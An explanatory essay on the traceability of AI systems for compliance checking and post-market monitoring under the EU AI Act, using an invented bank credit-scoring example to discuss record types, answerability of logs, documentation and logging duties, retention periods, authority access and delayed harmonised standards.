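# Traceability of AI Systems for Compliance Checking and Post-Market Monitoring

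## What does it mean to trace an AI system's behaviour?

Traceability of an AI system is the ability to establish from records how developers built the system, which version of it ran, and what it did on a given occasion. The term comes from engineering and has also been used in AI regulation since about 2019. The EU's 2024 AI Act connects traceability with checking that a system meets the legal requirements and monitoring how it performs once people use it.

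In the invented example used throughout, a bank scores loan applicants with a system bought from a vendor. A retrieval step fetches the applicant's account data from the bank's databases. A language model summarises the documents the applicant uploaded, such as payslips and tax returns. A scoring model then calculates a score from the account data and the summary. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 600. One applicant scores 540 and complains that the refusal is wrong.

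An investigator can check that complaint only if the bank and the vendor had already kept the necessary records when it arrived. The retrieval step may have fetched the account of another customer with the same name, or a balance that was a month out of date. To find out, the investigator needs the query, the time and a copy of the data that came back, because the account will have changed since. The language model may have left out a second income. Checking that requires the documents, the summary, the model version, its instructions and the settings that control how much its wording varies between runs. Perhaps the scoring model received correct inputs, but the vendor had installed a new version the week before. Perhaps the cut-off was 520 until somebody at the bank changed it. Records from the afternoon of the refusal would not reveal a problem in the system's design. Every step may have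 run as the vendor intended, but the vendor may have trained the scoring model on salaried employees, and this applicant is self-employed.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a similar scenario, in which a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Their list of what the bank's reviewers would need includes more organisational detail. It covers the model version, prompt templates and settings, as well as the switches that controlled the rollout, the approvals behind the release, any emergency fixes and the authorisation for each. They add that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They give no figures, but the claim is easy to believe of any firm where engineers and compliance staff keep separate records.

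### Records about the system and records from the system

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) sorts such material into two kinds, drawing on *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021). Records about the system concern how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it. They include design documents, training and test data, risk assessments, staff manuals and test reports, such as the vendor's report on the scoring model. Records from the system describe how it functioned. Most of these are logs, which are time-stamped entries that software writes automatically as events occur, such as the entry showing that the model returned 540 at 14:07.

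Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records of what should occur from records of what does occur. Much of the records' value as evidence comes from comparing the two kinds. Suppose the bank's manual requires a loan officer to read every refusal within 100 points of the cut-off, but the log shows that the refusal letter was sent four seconds after the score. An investigator with only one of these records would miss the breach.

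This sorting depends on what a record describes, not its format. A training log describes how the vendor built the model, even though software generated it. Some important information can't be captured automatically. If a loan officer overrides a score, the software can record the override and the time, but it can record the reason only if the officer types it in. Chappidi and colleagues call this manual entry "active" record-keeping and automatic logging "passive".

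Cobbe and colleagues explain why organisational records matter even when the disputed number came from a model. They draw on English administrative law, under which courts review a public decision as a process that begins before the decision and extends to its effects. They argue that problems with automated decisions often originate outside the model, in the purpose it is used for or in its designers' assumptions. They also describe an "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people running a system do not think to record an organisational fact because they do not realise it will matter. The bank's change of cut-off is the sort of fact that goes unrecorded for this reason. They mention only briefly that partial records can also lead people to blame the wrong part of the process. If the bank logs only the scoring model, the 540 will look like that model's error even when the summary left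 out half of the applicant's income.

An investigator also has to be able to tell whether the vendor's test report and the log from that afternoon refer to the same version of the scoring model. A matching version name is weak evidence, because someone can replace the file without changing the name.

A cryptographic hash makes a stronger link between the test report and the log. It is a short string of characters that a program computes from the contents of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single number in the file gives a different one, and with a sound hash function nobody can in practice construct a second file to match. The vendor can compute the hash of the scoring model on the day of the tests and record it in the test report, and the bank's software can record the hash of the file it loads in every log entry. If the two hashes match, the investigator knows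 that the model file used to score the applicant is identical to the one the vendor tested. If they differ, the investigator must find out by other means what changed and whether it mattered.

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes a real software pipeline in which the release name had been wrong for twelve releases in a row while every hash in the same file was correct. But a hash covers only the file it was computed from. The instructions to the language model may be a few lines of text in a separate file, and changing them can change the score without changing the scoring model's hash.

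### Who holds what

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines the legal roles. The provider, here the vendor, develops an AI system or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer, here the bank, uses the system under its own authority. If the vendor built another company's language model into the product, the Act calls the vendor a downstream provider, and that other company holds the records of how the model was developed.

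The Act lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses, which carry its strictest duties short of a ban. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating whether it meets the Act's requirements. Afterwards, a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on the market, can investigate it. The provider also carries out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to notice when it must correct or prevent something.

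This division splits the evidence between the vendor and the bank. The vendor has most of the records about the system and must monitor it, but the refusals happen at the bank. The applicant has neither set of records, and they can be harder to obtain when the bank buys the system from an outside supplier. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant asked how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies and was refused an explanation because the system belonged to a third party and intellectual property rights protected it.

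### Three uses of one word

The engineering sense of traceability is the least demanding. In the passage Azarang quotes, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an international standard for software life-cycle processes, treats traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between two or more "logical entities", such as requirements, system elements, verifications and tasks. In the bank's system, an engineer might trace the requirement that the summary list every source of income to the instruction that implements it, and then to the test that checks it. A vendor can complete this kind of trace before anyone has applied to the bank, and it need not cover any particular refusal.

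Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, asks for much more: an account of how a system worked, how its makers created it and what they wanted it for, clear enough for a reader to understand why the system behaves as it does. For the bank, that would include why the vendor let a language model's summary feed a credit score, and what the bank wanted from the purchase. Explaining the behaviour is the hard part, because on a strict reading even a perfect set of records falls short if nobody can explain why the scoring model gives these inputs a score of 540. A looser reading, which fits Kroll's emphasis on human decisions, would accept an account of why people built the system as they did.

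The AI Act uses the term "traceability" without defining it, and the term is not among the 68 definitions in Article 3. The closest the Act comes to an explanation is in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons but are not themselves binding. The European Commission's text of *Recital 71* ties traceability to comprehensible information on how a high-risk system was developed and how it performs throughout its lifetime. The term therefore covers both development and operation, and so records of both. The recital does not specify how fine the links must be, whether down to a version number or down to individual training datasets.

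Traceability had been linked to transparency, safety and accountability by the time Recital 71 set it beside compliance checks and monitoring, and nobody along the way had to settle exactly what it required. On 8 April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the Commission, presented seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page lists traceability as a help towards one of them, transparency. PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, restates the group's reasoning that documenting datasets, labelling and algorithms lets people identify why a decision was wrong and so prevent a repetition. Six weeks later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) called on those who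 build and run AI systems to "ensure traceability" of datasets, processes and decisions, and put this under robustness, security and safety. The OECD revised its principles in 2024, and nearly the same sentence now appears in its *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, that now endorse the principles. The EU's legislators drew on the expert group. Under Recital 7, in the final text from the Council of the European Union, the rules for high-risk systems should take the group's guidelines into account. *Recital 27* repeats the seven principles and describes transparency as allowing "appropriate traceability and explainability".

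From here on, traceability means the ability to use records to link a system's behaviour to its version, its components, how its developers built it and the people responsible. This is close to the definition that Ojewale and colleagues use. It goes further than the ISO definition because it starts from something the system did, but it demands less than Kroll's because it requires only links, not an explanation. If traceability required an explanation, hardly any system that contains a large neural network would count as traceable, and we could not ask how much records achieve without one. Traceability is also a matter of degree. The bank may be able to trace the 540 to a model version and to the manager who set the cut-off, but not to the training data.

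### Provenance, transparency, interpretability and accountability

Azarang distinguishes traceability, which concerns how things relate to one another, from provenance, which concerns where a thing came from. The bank may know which loan histories the vendor used to train version 4 of the scoring model without knowing whether that version scored this applicant.

Transparency concerns what outsiders can see. The bank could hold a complete trace of the refusal and show the applicant none of it. The expert group was right that traceability helps transparency, but it does so only when the holder discloses the records in a usable form. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information, or the wrong kind, can itself conceal. If the bank answered the complaint with forty thousand lines of log, the applicant would understand the refusal no better than before.

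Interpretability is the ability to explain an output by the computations inside the model. Records can establish that version 4 produced a score of 540 from these inputs, but explaining why it did not produce 620 requires understanding the model's internal computations. A system can be traceable without being interpretable, and vice versa. If the vendor had supplied a simple points table instead of a neural network, any clerk could explain a score from it, but the refusal would still be untraceable if nobody had logged which edition of the table was in use.

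Accountability is a relationship between people or institutions. Chappidi and colleagues use Mark Bovens's model, in which an actor owes an account of its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can examine the account and respond to it. The OECD distinguishes accountability from liability, which refers to the adverse legal consequences of what someone did or failed to do. Records may link the bank's refusal of the applicant to the manager who raised the cut-off to 600, but the bank is accountable for the change only if someone with authority over it can demand the reasons and have the refusal put right.

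## Why would compliance checking depend on records?

The bank needs records to answer one applicant's complaint. The AI Act rests on a broader claim, that authorities need records to check whether a high-risk system meets the law at all. Recital 71, in the European Commission's text, calls the information that makes a system traceable "essential" for verifying compliance too. Having that information, it continues, requires records and technical documentation, meaning the file on design, data, testing and risk management that the provider keeps for authorities. The recital gives little of the reasoning in between. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

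1. The legal requirements concern how developers made the system and how it performs throughout its lifetime.
2. Nobody can observe many of these facts from outside the system, or recover them later.
3. Authorities usually come from outside, and later.
4. An authority can therefore establish those facts only if somebody recorded them at the time.
5. So verifying compliance requires records.

Steps 2 and 3 are a reconstruction, but the conclusion does not follow without them. To see why step 2 is plausible, suppose two vendors train the same scoring model on the same loan histories and end up with identical model files. One vendor examined the histories for bias before training and found nothing to correct, while the other never checked. The Act requires providers to examine training data for possible biases, so only the first vendor has complied, but no test of the models could show which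 vendor that was. Step 3 holds even for checks before a system goes on sale, because the vendor has already chosen and cleaned the data by the time an assessor examines the finished product.

The word "many" in step 2 limits the conclusion. If some requirements cannot be checked without records, an authority needs records to verify compliance with the whole list, but it may not need them for every check.

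Records alone may not be enough to check compliance. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) distinguishes what common protections for records can show from what they can't. A hash lets a reader detect changes to a record, but the record may have been false from the start. A signature shows which key signed an approval, but not whether the signer had the authority to give it. Lodging the hash with an outside time-stamping service shows that the record existed by a certain date, but not that the organisation kept every record it should have.

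For that last gap, Brömme suggests a simple measure of coverage, C = M / N, where N is the number of events that the rules require somebody to record and M is the number of those with a validated record. Suppose the bank issues 200 of the near-cut-off refusals that a loan officer has to read in one month. If the log holds 180 validated reviews, C is 0.9. The bank has to take N from a separate source, such as the refusal letters it sent. If it counted N from the review log itself, both numbers would leave out the missing reviews and C would always be 1. Even a true value of 1 would not show that the officers read the refusals carefully.

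### Are some systems too opaque to check?

The value of records to an authority depends largely on whether people can understand machine-learning systems. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that they can, and calls the opposing view a category error. People chose a purpose for the system and judged it good enough for that purpose, and outsiders can ask for their reasons even if nobody can follow the computations. Kroll describes two routes to understanding a system. "Intensional" understanding comes from its design: its purpose, how it achieves that purpose, and why the developers chose this approach over others. "Extensional" understanding comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and outcomes.

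The intensional route requires records. On this view, reviewers who have the source code still need to know how the developers set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice. In one of Kroll's examples, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and so repay more often, but wearing good clothes does not make anyone creditworthy. A reviewer who knows that clothing is among the inputs can reject the model on that ground without tracing its computations.

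Kroll's argument is convincing about responsibility. A vendor that fields a system it cannot justify has made a choice, and Kroll is prepared to call some such choices malpractice. The argument is less convincing about whether the information is available. Kroll writes that information about the design process "almost always exists", but also that insufficiently documented development is "remarkably common". Both can be true if developers know things they have not written down, but an authority cannot inspect unwritten knowledge, which is a reason to require records by law. The paper also predates the spread of large language models. A vendor that builds another company's language model into its product can explain why it thought the model was fit to summarise payslips, but it did not make the choices behind the model and may not know them.

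Three years later, in *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll examined how AI principles and policy documents from around the world phrase the idea, derived the requirements that a duty of traceability would place on software systems, and matched those requirements with the available tools and procedures. Practitioners had no adequate means to meet some of them.

The US Defense Department's "Traceable" principle, as reproduced in Carnegie Mellon University's *Responsible AI* (2021), helps explain why the first translation is hard. It calls for "relevant personnel" to "possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. An engineer cannot build to that wording until somebody decides who the relevant personnel are, what they have to understand and which files would show it. Kroll's map dates from January 2021, before most companies had language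 models in their products, so its list of gaps has probably changed. But a legislator can still require a record that nobody yet knows how to produce, which remains a problem for Recital 71.

### When does a record contain the answer?

Even a complete, untampered log may not be enough to answer the authority's question. Janssen (2026) proposes a test for this in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. A yes-or-no finding of fact D that the authority has to make is answerable from the record E if some procedure f gives the true answer, f(E), in every case within the question's scope. No such procedure exists if two situations with different true answers could leave identical records. This is the same reasoning as in the example of the two vendors, applied to the log instead of the model.

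Janssen applies the test to questions about whether one event, of a certain legal category, stood in a certain relation to another. An investigator can answer such a question, on this criterion, only from a record with two features. It must classify events in the legally relevant terms, and it must carry the relation on which the answer depends, such as where some data came from or whether a person's authority was still valid. A bare log has neither. It shows that an action happened, when, and whether the system's rules permitted it. Janssen gives four questions that such a log cannot settle:

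| Question | What the bare log leaves out | What the record has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | Whether the content was protected and the channel led outside | Categories for the data and the channel |
| Was a human able to intervene? | Whether anyone had the authority and the time to stop the action | Who could override at that moment, and how long they had |
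| Did the information barrier hold? | Whether a message derived from a confidential source | A link from source to message, with each side of the barrier marked |
| Was delegated authority valid when used? | Whether the authority had expired, or someone had revoked or limited it | The grant, its scope, its dates and any revocation |

Janssen works through the third question. An organisation runs two AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. Agent A can read a deal room, which holds confidential information about a transaction. Agent B can send messages to the trading desk. Nothing derived from the deal room may reach the desk.

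Suppose that on Monday A reads a file and leaves a note in a shared folder, and B bases its message to the traders on that note. On Tuesday A reads the file again, but B bases its message on a public news report. The barrier failed on Monday and held on Tuesday. If the log covers only the read and the send, it contains the same two entries for each day, all of them permitted by the rules, so an investigator could not tell from it which day the breach occurred. A record that linked the message to the note and the note to the file, and that marked the deal room and the desk as opposite sides of the barrier, would show that it occurred on Monday.

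A stricter reading of the barrier, which computer scientists call noninterference, is harder to check. It requires that B's messages would have been the same whatever the deal room contained. The record of one run cannot establish this without further knowledge of how the system works, because it does not show what B would have sent if the deal room's contents had been different.

The links also have to pass through places where software can record them. Janssen excludes information carried in a model's internal state, information that a person reads on one screen and types into another, and summaries that lose the connection to their sources. The last exclusion matters for the bank because its system produces a summary as an intermediate step. The bank can record which payslips went into the language model and which summary came out, but those records don't show which payslip, if any, a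 particular sentence is based on.

Ojewale and colleagues read the Act's logging duty as letting regulators verify whether a system operated in line with its intended purpose. If Janssen is right, a provider could meet at least part of that duty with a bare log and leave all four questions unanswered. Adding more entries of the same kind would not help much.

However, the general statement of the criterion is too strong. It requires both classification and relation, but the entry for the first question requires only categories, and Janssen's plan for testing the criterion allows for questions that depend on classification alone. A more modest rule still holds, that a record must contain whatever the answer depends on. This is close to a truism, but it is useful to the vendor's engineers, who would otherwise log what is convenient. They would do better to start with the questions an authority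 is likely to ask and choose the log's fields to answer them. The log need not include the classification from the start, since Janssen accepts an equivalent form. For example, if the log keeps the full text of a message, a lawyer can decide later whether the content was protected.

The planned experiment would give three panels of practitioners the same cases. The first panel would see only the action log, the second would also see where the data came from, and the third would see both plus the legal categories. Participants could answer that they cannot tell. If the first panel did as well as the third on the relational questions, the criterion would be false or trivial. Recruitment had not begun when Janssen's report came out in July 2026, so for now the argument rests on constructed examples.

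The criterion does not cover fairness, robustness or non-discrimination, because these concern patterns across many outputs. A perfect record of one refusal would not show whether the bank scores women and men the same way.

### What can an authority check without the provider's records?

"Precondition" is too strong a word for patterns of that kind. An authority with access to the running system could measure its accuracy without any of the vendor's documentation. It would collect a few thousand past loans, feed the original applications to the system and compare the scores with what the borrowers repaid. The main difficulty is that nobody knows whether the people whom lenders refused would have repaid, so the test covers only those who got a loan.

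The authority could also submit paired applications that differ in one trait, such as the applicant's sex. Because the language model's wording may vary between runs, the tester would first submit the same application several times to measure how much the score varies without any change to the application. If the paired scores consistently differ by more than that, the trait affects the score, regardless of how the model works internally. The method can miss indirect discrimination, because changing the stated sex leaves the job title and the career break unchanged, and the model may use those instead.

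Kroll cites a well-known outside check of this kind, in which the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS in 2016. COMPAS rates the risk that people under arrest will be arrested again, and it informs bail decisions in the United States. ProPublica found that the tool wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll adds that this disparity follows mathematically from the two groups' different arrest rates and the design requirement that a score should correspond to the same risk for everyone. The outside check established the disparity, but it takes records or the developers' own testimony to establish whether they had noticed the conflict between equal error rates and scores that mean the same for everyone, and why they settled it as they did.

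Outside tests also describe only the system the tester has. As the case of the identical models shows, they cannot establish which data the vendor examined for bias. They also cannot establish which version ran on the afternoon of the refusal, since the vendor may have replaced it, or whether a loan officer could have stopped the letter that went out four seconds after the score, since that depends on who was on duty, what authority they had and whether the software would have waited for them.

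Such facts may also be available outside the provider's official file. The bank has its own logs, an old backup may hold the earlier model, and an engineer may remember what the team did with the data. But an authority can't count on finding these substitutes, and most of them are also records, though nobody kept them for compliance checking. Recital 71 is therefore close to right about past events and the steps people took in development. For accuracy and differences in treatment, records make a check easier and tie its result to a particular version, but an authority can manage without them.

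Compliance checking depends on records partly because the Act requires providers to manage risks, examine data and arrange for human oversight. An authority can hardly check whether providers took these steps without some record of them. If the Act only set a maximum error rate for credit scoring, an authority could enforce most of it by testing.

### The objection that documentation produces paper compliance

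When a law bases compliance checks on documents, organisations have a reason to produce documents whether or not their systems improve. Chappidi and colleagues note that staff may also change how they work to evade the record-keeping.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, finds the same problem throughout the history of American regulation. Since Congress created the first modern federal regulatory agency in 1887, to regulate the railways, courts have struggled to judge the technical decisions of expert bodies, so they came to review the record and the procedure instead. They could check that an agency had given reasons, but not whether the reasons were good. Agencies responded with what Caputo calls defensive documentation. For example, a recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles changed one number, but it took three years and drew 700,000 public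 comments, and the explanation, which the law requires to be "concise", ran to 200 pages.

Research on software engineering suggests that records can also become wrong without any bad faith. According to *ReqToCode* (2026), the usual tools store the links between requirements and code as separate data, so a developer can delete the function that implements a requirement without getting a warning. The paper cites a study of 55 practitioners that described traceability as laborious manual work that rapid software changes keep undoing. The vendor's file might still link the rule that summaries must list every source of income to an instruction somebody removed in March.

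*When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes an unnamed company whose large system, assembled from many tools and third-party components, lacked consistent trace links. It concludes that the literature may have overstated the need for traceability in understanding how a system fits together. However, the paper covers only one company and considers only how well its own engineers understand the system. They can ask a colleague, which a market surveillance authority cannot do. The case is better evidence of how hard it is to keep links up to date than of whether outsiders can do without them.

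Accurate links would not fully answer the objection either. As Azarang points out, some technical definitions of traceability already require each element of a product to establish its reason for existing, but somebody still has to judge whether that reason is a good one, because this cannot be determined from a traced record alone.

One reply is that compliance on paper alone works only until someone compares the records with the system. Kroll observes that software tests are often among the most up-to-date documentation a system has. An authority can rerun the vendor's tests, and if the results differ from those in the file, either the report is false or the system is not the one the vendor tested. A false statement in the file also gives the authority a specific claim to refute and usually shows who made it, whereas a vendor that wrote nothing down can always claim to have done the work.

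Caputo criticizes accumulated procedure but gives a more elaborate answer. US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for systems that agencies rely on to make rules or decide cases. It would cover the system's role in the decision, the sources of its data and any known gaps, its measured performance for different groups, the results of attempts to make it fail, and the plan for monitoring it. It would also include a log of changes, the names of the responsible officials and any vendor limits on disclosure. Low-stakes systems would need much less documentation.

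In the dossier, the agency would record which explanations the system can produce and how unreliable they are known to be. Nobody would have to explain fully how the model reaches its outputs. Caputo thinks a duty to explain each decision would do harm because it invites a plausible story written after the fact. Courts would instead presume that the technical side of a decision is reasonable if the agency had put the system through a defined audit with independent verification. People who challenge a decision could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the agency's evaluation missed. One evaluation could cover thousands of decisions, so the paperwork should grow more slowly than the caseload.

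It is uncertain whether this would escape the objection. The dossier is an untested proposal for American agencies, and Caputo concedes that courts could confirm that the documents exist but not that they are accurate. Checking their accuracy would fall to audit units inside the agencies, to outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, and to a central office for the systems with the greatest impact. If a court checks only whether an audit took place, it is again reviewing procedure, and it is one step further removed from the system itself.

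Some of Caputo's suggested checks avoid this problem because they compare the dossier with what people did. If officials approve an AI's recommendations faster than anyone could read them, or never override it, the human review described in the dossier is not taking place. The bank's four-second refusal letter would fail the same check.

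## Which records does the law require, and who may see them?

The AI Act puts most of the record-keeping on the vendor, which must write a technical file and build logging into the system. The bank mainly has to keep the logs it controls. Neither duty applies yet, because the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. For credit scoring, they now begin on 2 December 2027.

### The technical file

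Article 11 requires the vendor to write the technical documentation before it sells the system and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must be clear enough for an authority to assess this. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's text, lists the minimum contents. These include the system's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones, and the versions of relevant software. The vendor must also give its main design choices and the reasons for them, name any pre-trained models it used, describe where the training data came from and how it cleaned the data, and include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

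For the bank's system, the file should explain why a language model's summary feeds the credit score. It should also let an authority find out that the vendor trained the scoring model on salaried employees. It would not show what happened to the applicant who scored 540. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that even the most detailed requirement about components, a description of how they "build on or feed into each other", produces only a general diagram of the pipeline.

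*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amendment that postponed these duties, lets small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps" supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form. The Commission must design the form, and outside assessors must accept it. Mahale notes that the form did not exist as of September 2026. Its level of detail will matter a good deal if many of the companies selling high-risk systems turn out to be small.

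### What the system has to log

Logging is first of all a design requirement. In the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs have to serve three purposes, but the Article names no particular events for a credit-scoring system. The vendor has to work out what each purpose requires, and might choose events like these:

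| Purpose in Article 12 | Events the bank's system might log |
|---|---|
| Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification | A sudden fall in scores; the installation of a new scoring model |
| Helping the vendor monitor the system after release | Scores, errors and overrides by loan officers |
| Helping the bank monitor the system in operation | Failed account lookups; refusal letters sent without a review |

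Mahale traces the cross-references behind each purpose and finds that none of them requires a record of individual components. The provisions on risk concern the whole system. Those on monitoring after release also cover its interaction with other AI systems, but not its individual components. The vendor could therefore serve all three purposes reasonably well by logging only a time, a version and a score for each application, with no record of whose account the retrieval step fetched.

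This is a fair reading of the cross-references, but Article 12 also requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". An authority could argue that a system for deciding who gets credit will attract complaints from individuals, so a log that doesn't let anyone reconstruct an individual refusal is not appropriate to that purpose. No authority can test this argument until the duty applies.

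Article 12 lists minimum log contents for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The logs must record when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. An investigator at the bank would want similar records: the time of the application, the account database, the uploaded documents and the name of the loan officer. The Act doesn't specifically require any of these for credit scoring.

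### How long the records last

The vendor must keep the technical documentation for ten years after it places the system on the market. According to activeMind.legal's text of *Article 18*, the same period covers the records of its quality management system, the declaration that the system conforms to the Act, and any decisions by outside assessors. The list does not include the training data or the model file. The vendor's quality management system must include a procedure for retaining data, but the Act does not set how long the data must be kept. Eight years later, an authority might be able to read a description of version 4 of the scoring model but not run the model itself.

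The vendor can delete logs much sooner. *Article 19*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires it to keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Ten years is twenty times that minimum, as Mahale observes. Six months looks too short to be "appropriate" for credit scoring, because borrowers can take years to default and an applicant refused in January may not complain until September. But the logs may contain payslips and account balances, and data protection law does not allow the bank and the vendor to keep personal data longer than they need it.

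The bank must also keep logs under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, which has a special rule for financial institutions. They keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so that law largely determines how long they keep them in practice. Under the same Article, following the financial rules on internal governance counts as meeting the bank's duty to monitor the system. Mahale objects that financial record-keeping was not designed to show which part of an AI system caused a decision. The vendor is not a financial institution, so the ordinary rule applies to it.

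Each retention duty covers only the logs controlled by the company that has the duty. The bank controls most of the logs if it runs the system on its own servers, and the vendor does if it hosts the system. If the vendor sends the applicant's documents to another company's language model, that company may hold the only log of the model call. Neither retention duty applies to that company, because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the credit-scoring system.

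A contract can close part of this gap. Article 25 requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. A careful vendor would include in the contract access to the supplier's logs and a minimum retention period for them. The European Union's amendment allows authorities to fine breaches of this duty.

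California has a simpler retention rule, but it covers only employment. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in effect since 1 October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated-decision systems for four years. This includes the system's inputs and outputs, as well as data used to develop or customise it for a particular employer. If the bank ranked job applicants in California with a similar system, it would have to keep their data and scores for eight times the EU minimum. Once it learned of a formal discrimination complaint, it would also have to keep the relevant records until the case ended. But the rule applies only to records an employer has created or received, and does not require systems to log their intermediate steps, so the bank might still have no record of what the language model left out.

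### Who may ask for the records

For credit scoring, the vendor carries out the conformity assessment itself. According to Recital 43 of the amendment, assessment by an outside body currently applies only to biometric systems among the listed uses. The first outsider to read the vendor's file may therefore be an official following up a complaint.

When an authority makes a reasoned request, the vendor must supply all the information and documents needed to show that the system complies, and give access to the logs under its control. ai-act-law.eu's text of *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* places these duties only on providers. Authorities can also obtain the bank's logs, because Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with them and Article 74, in the European Commission's text of *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*, extends the EU's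 general market surveillance law to AI systems. That law lets officials demand documents and data from companies. For a bank's credit-scoring system, the market surveillance authority will normally be the national financial supervisor.

Article 74 also gives these authorities access to the training, validation and testing data. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have found checks based on the documentation and data insufficient or exhausted them. Mahale argued in an earlier draft that the Act gave authorities no access to records of a system's execution, but withdrew the claim after finding that Article 21 grants it. The remaining objection is that authorities have a right to see the log, but the provider largely decides what it contains, except in biometric identification.

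Under Article 77 as amended, a national equality body can also ask the market surveillance authority for any documentation created or maintained under the Act that the body needs for its work. The authority must pass the documentation on, getting it from the vendor or the bank first if necessary.

None of these provisions lets the applicant see the file or the logs. The applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority and use data protection law to ask the bank for their own personal data. Article 86 of the Act also contains a right to an explanation, but it is disputed whether anyone can use it yet.

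### Can a standard supply the missing detail?

The vendor might expect a harmonised standard to specify what a log should contain. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write such standards at the Commission's request. If the Commission then publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but most vendors would welcome this presumption.

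The current request for AI standards, M/613, dates from June 2025 and replaced a 2023 request that the Commission had based on the unfinished Act. It covers logging in two sentences, which require the standards to set out specifications for record-keeping that cover "all elements referred to in Article 12". Mahale calls this circular because the Act leaves the detail to the standard, and the request for the standard refers back to the Act.

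The argument shows that no binding text specifies what a log for credit scoring must contain. The standard could still set specific requirements, because Article 12 states three purposes and standards committees routinely translate purposes into technical requirements. Mahale acknowledges that the request uses the same wording for several other subjects. The more serious consequence is that a technical committee, without instructions from the legislator, will make choices that determine what an authority can later find out.

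The opening pages of the draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, are public, although Mahale also wrote that drafts at this stage are not. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), as the draft is titled, has a clause called "Events to log", with subheadings on hazardous situations, potential substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and help for deployers who monitor a system. These are the purposes in Article 12, in the same order, which fits Mahale's account of where the committee had to look for the standard's content.

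Other headings suggest that the draft goes further than Article 12, with clauses on identifying which events to log, continually reassessing that choice, and storage and retention. The introduction mentions "levels of traceability" and requirements for "how to determine exactly which events are logged". That sounds more like a method for each vendor to apply to its own system than a fixed list. Two vendors of credit-scoring systems could then follow the standard and keep different logs, although an authority could still check how each had made its choice. The clauses on events for systems in general take up about three pages, roughly the same as those on remote biometric identification alone.

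Some of the detail may come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which the European draft cites as a source of requirements. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation, while the European one connects it to the Act and contains the annex needed for a presumption of conformity.

Neither standard yet gives the vendor that presumption. National standards bodies gathered comments on the European draft in a public enquiry that ran until 20 August 2026. They voted on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), the draft of the international standard, between November 2025 and February 2026, and Smith reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. DIN, the German standards body, now dates the international standard 2026 on its project page for *Artificial intelligence – AI system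 logging*, but still lists the European version as a final draft. Mahale searched the *Official Journal* in September and found no reference to any harmonised standard under the Act. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the logging duty begins for credit scoring.

### When the duties begin

The late standards are one reason why the EU changed the calendar. The duties for high-risk systems would have started on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses. In the amendment's recitals, the legislators explain that standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names credit assessment among the uses affected. The main dates for records are now:

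| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, and most of the Act's remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2027 | Documentation, logging and retention for listed uses such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

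Many systems will remain exempt from the December 2027 duties after that date. Under Article 111(2) as amended, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39, what counts is the date of the first sale, so a vendor that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same type and model for years without an Annex IV file or an Article 12 log, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a system for a private bank has no such deadline.

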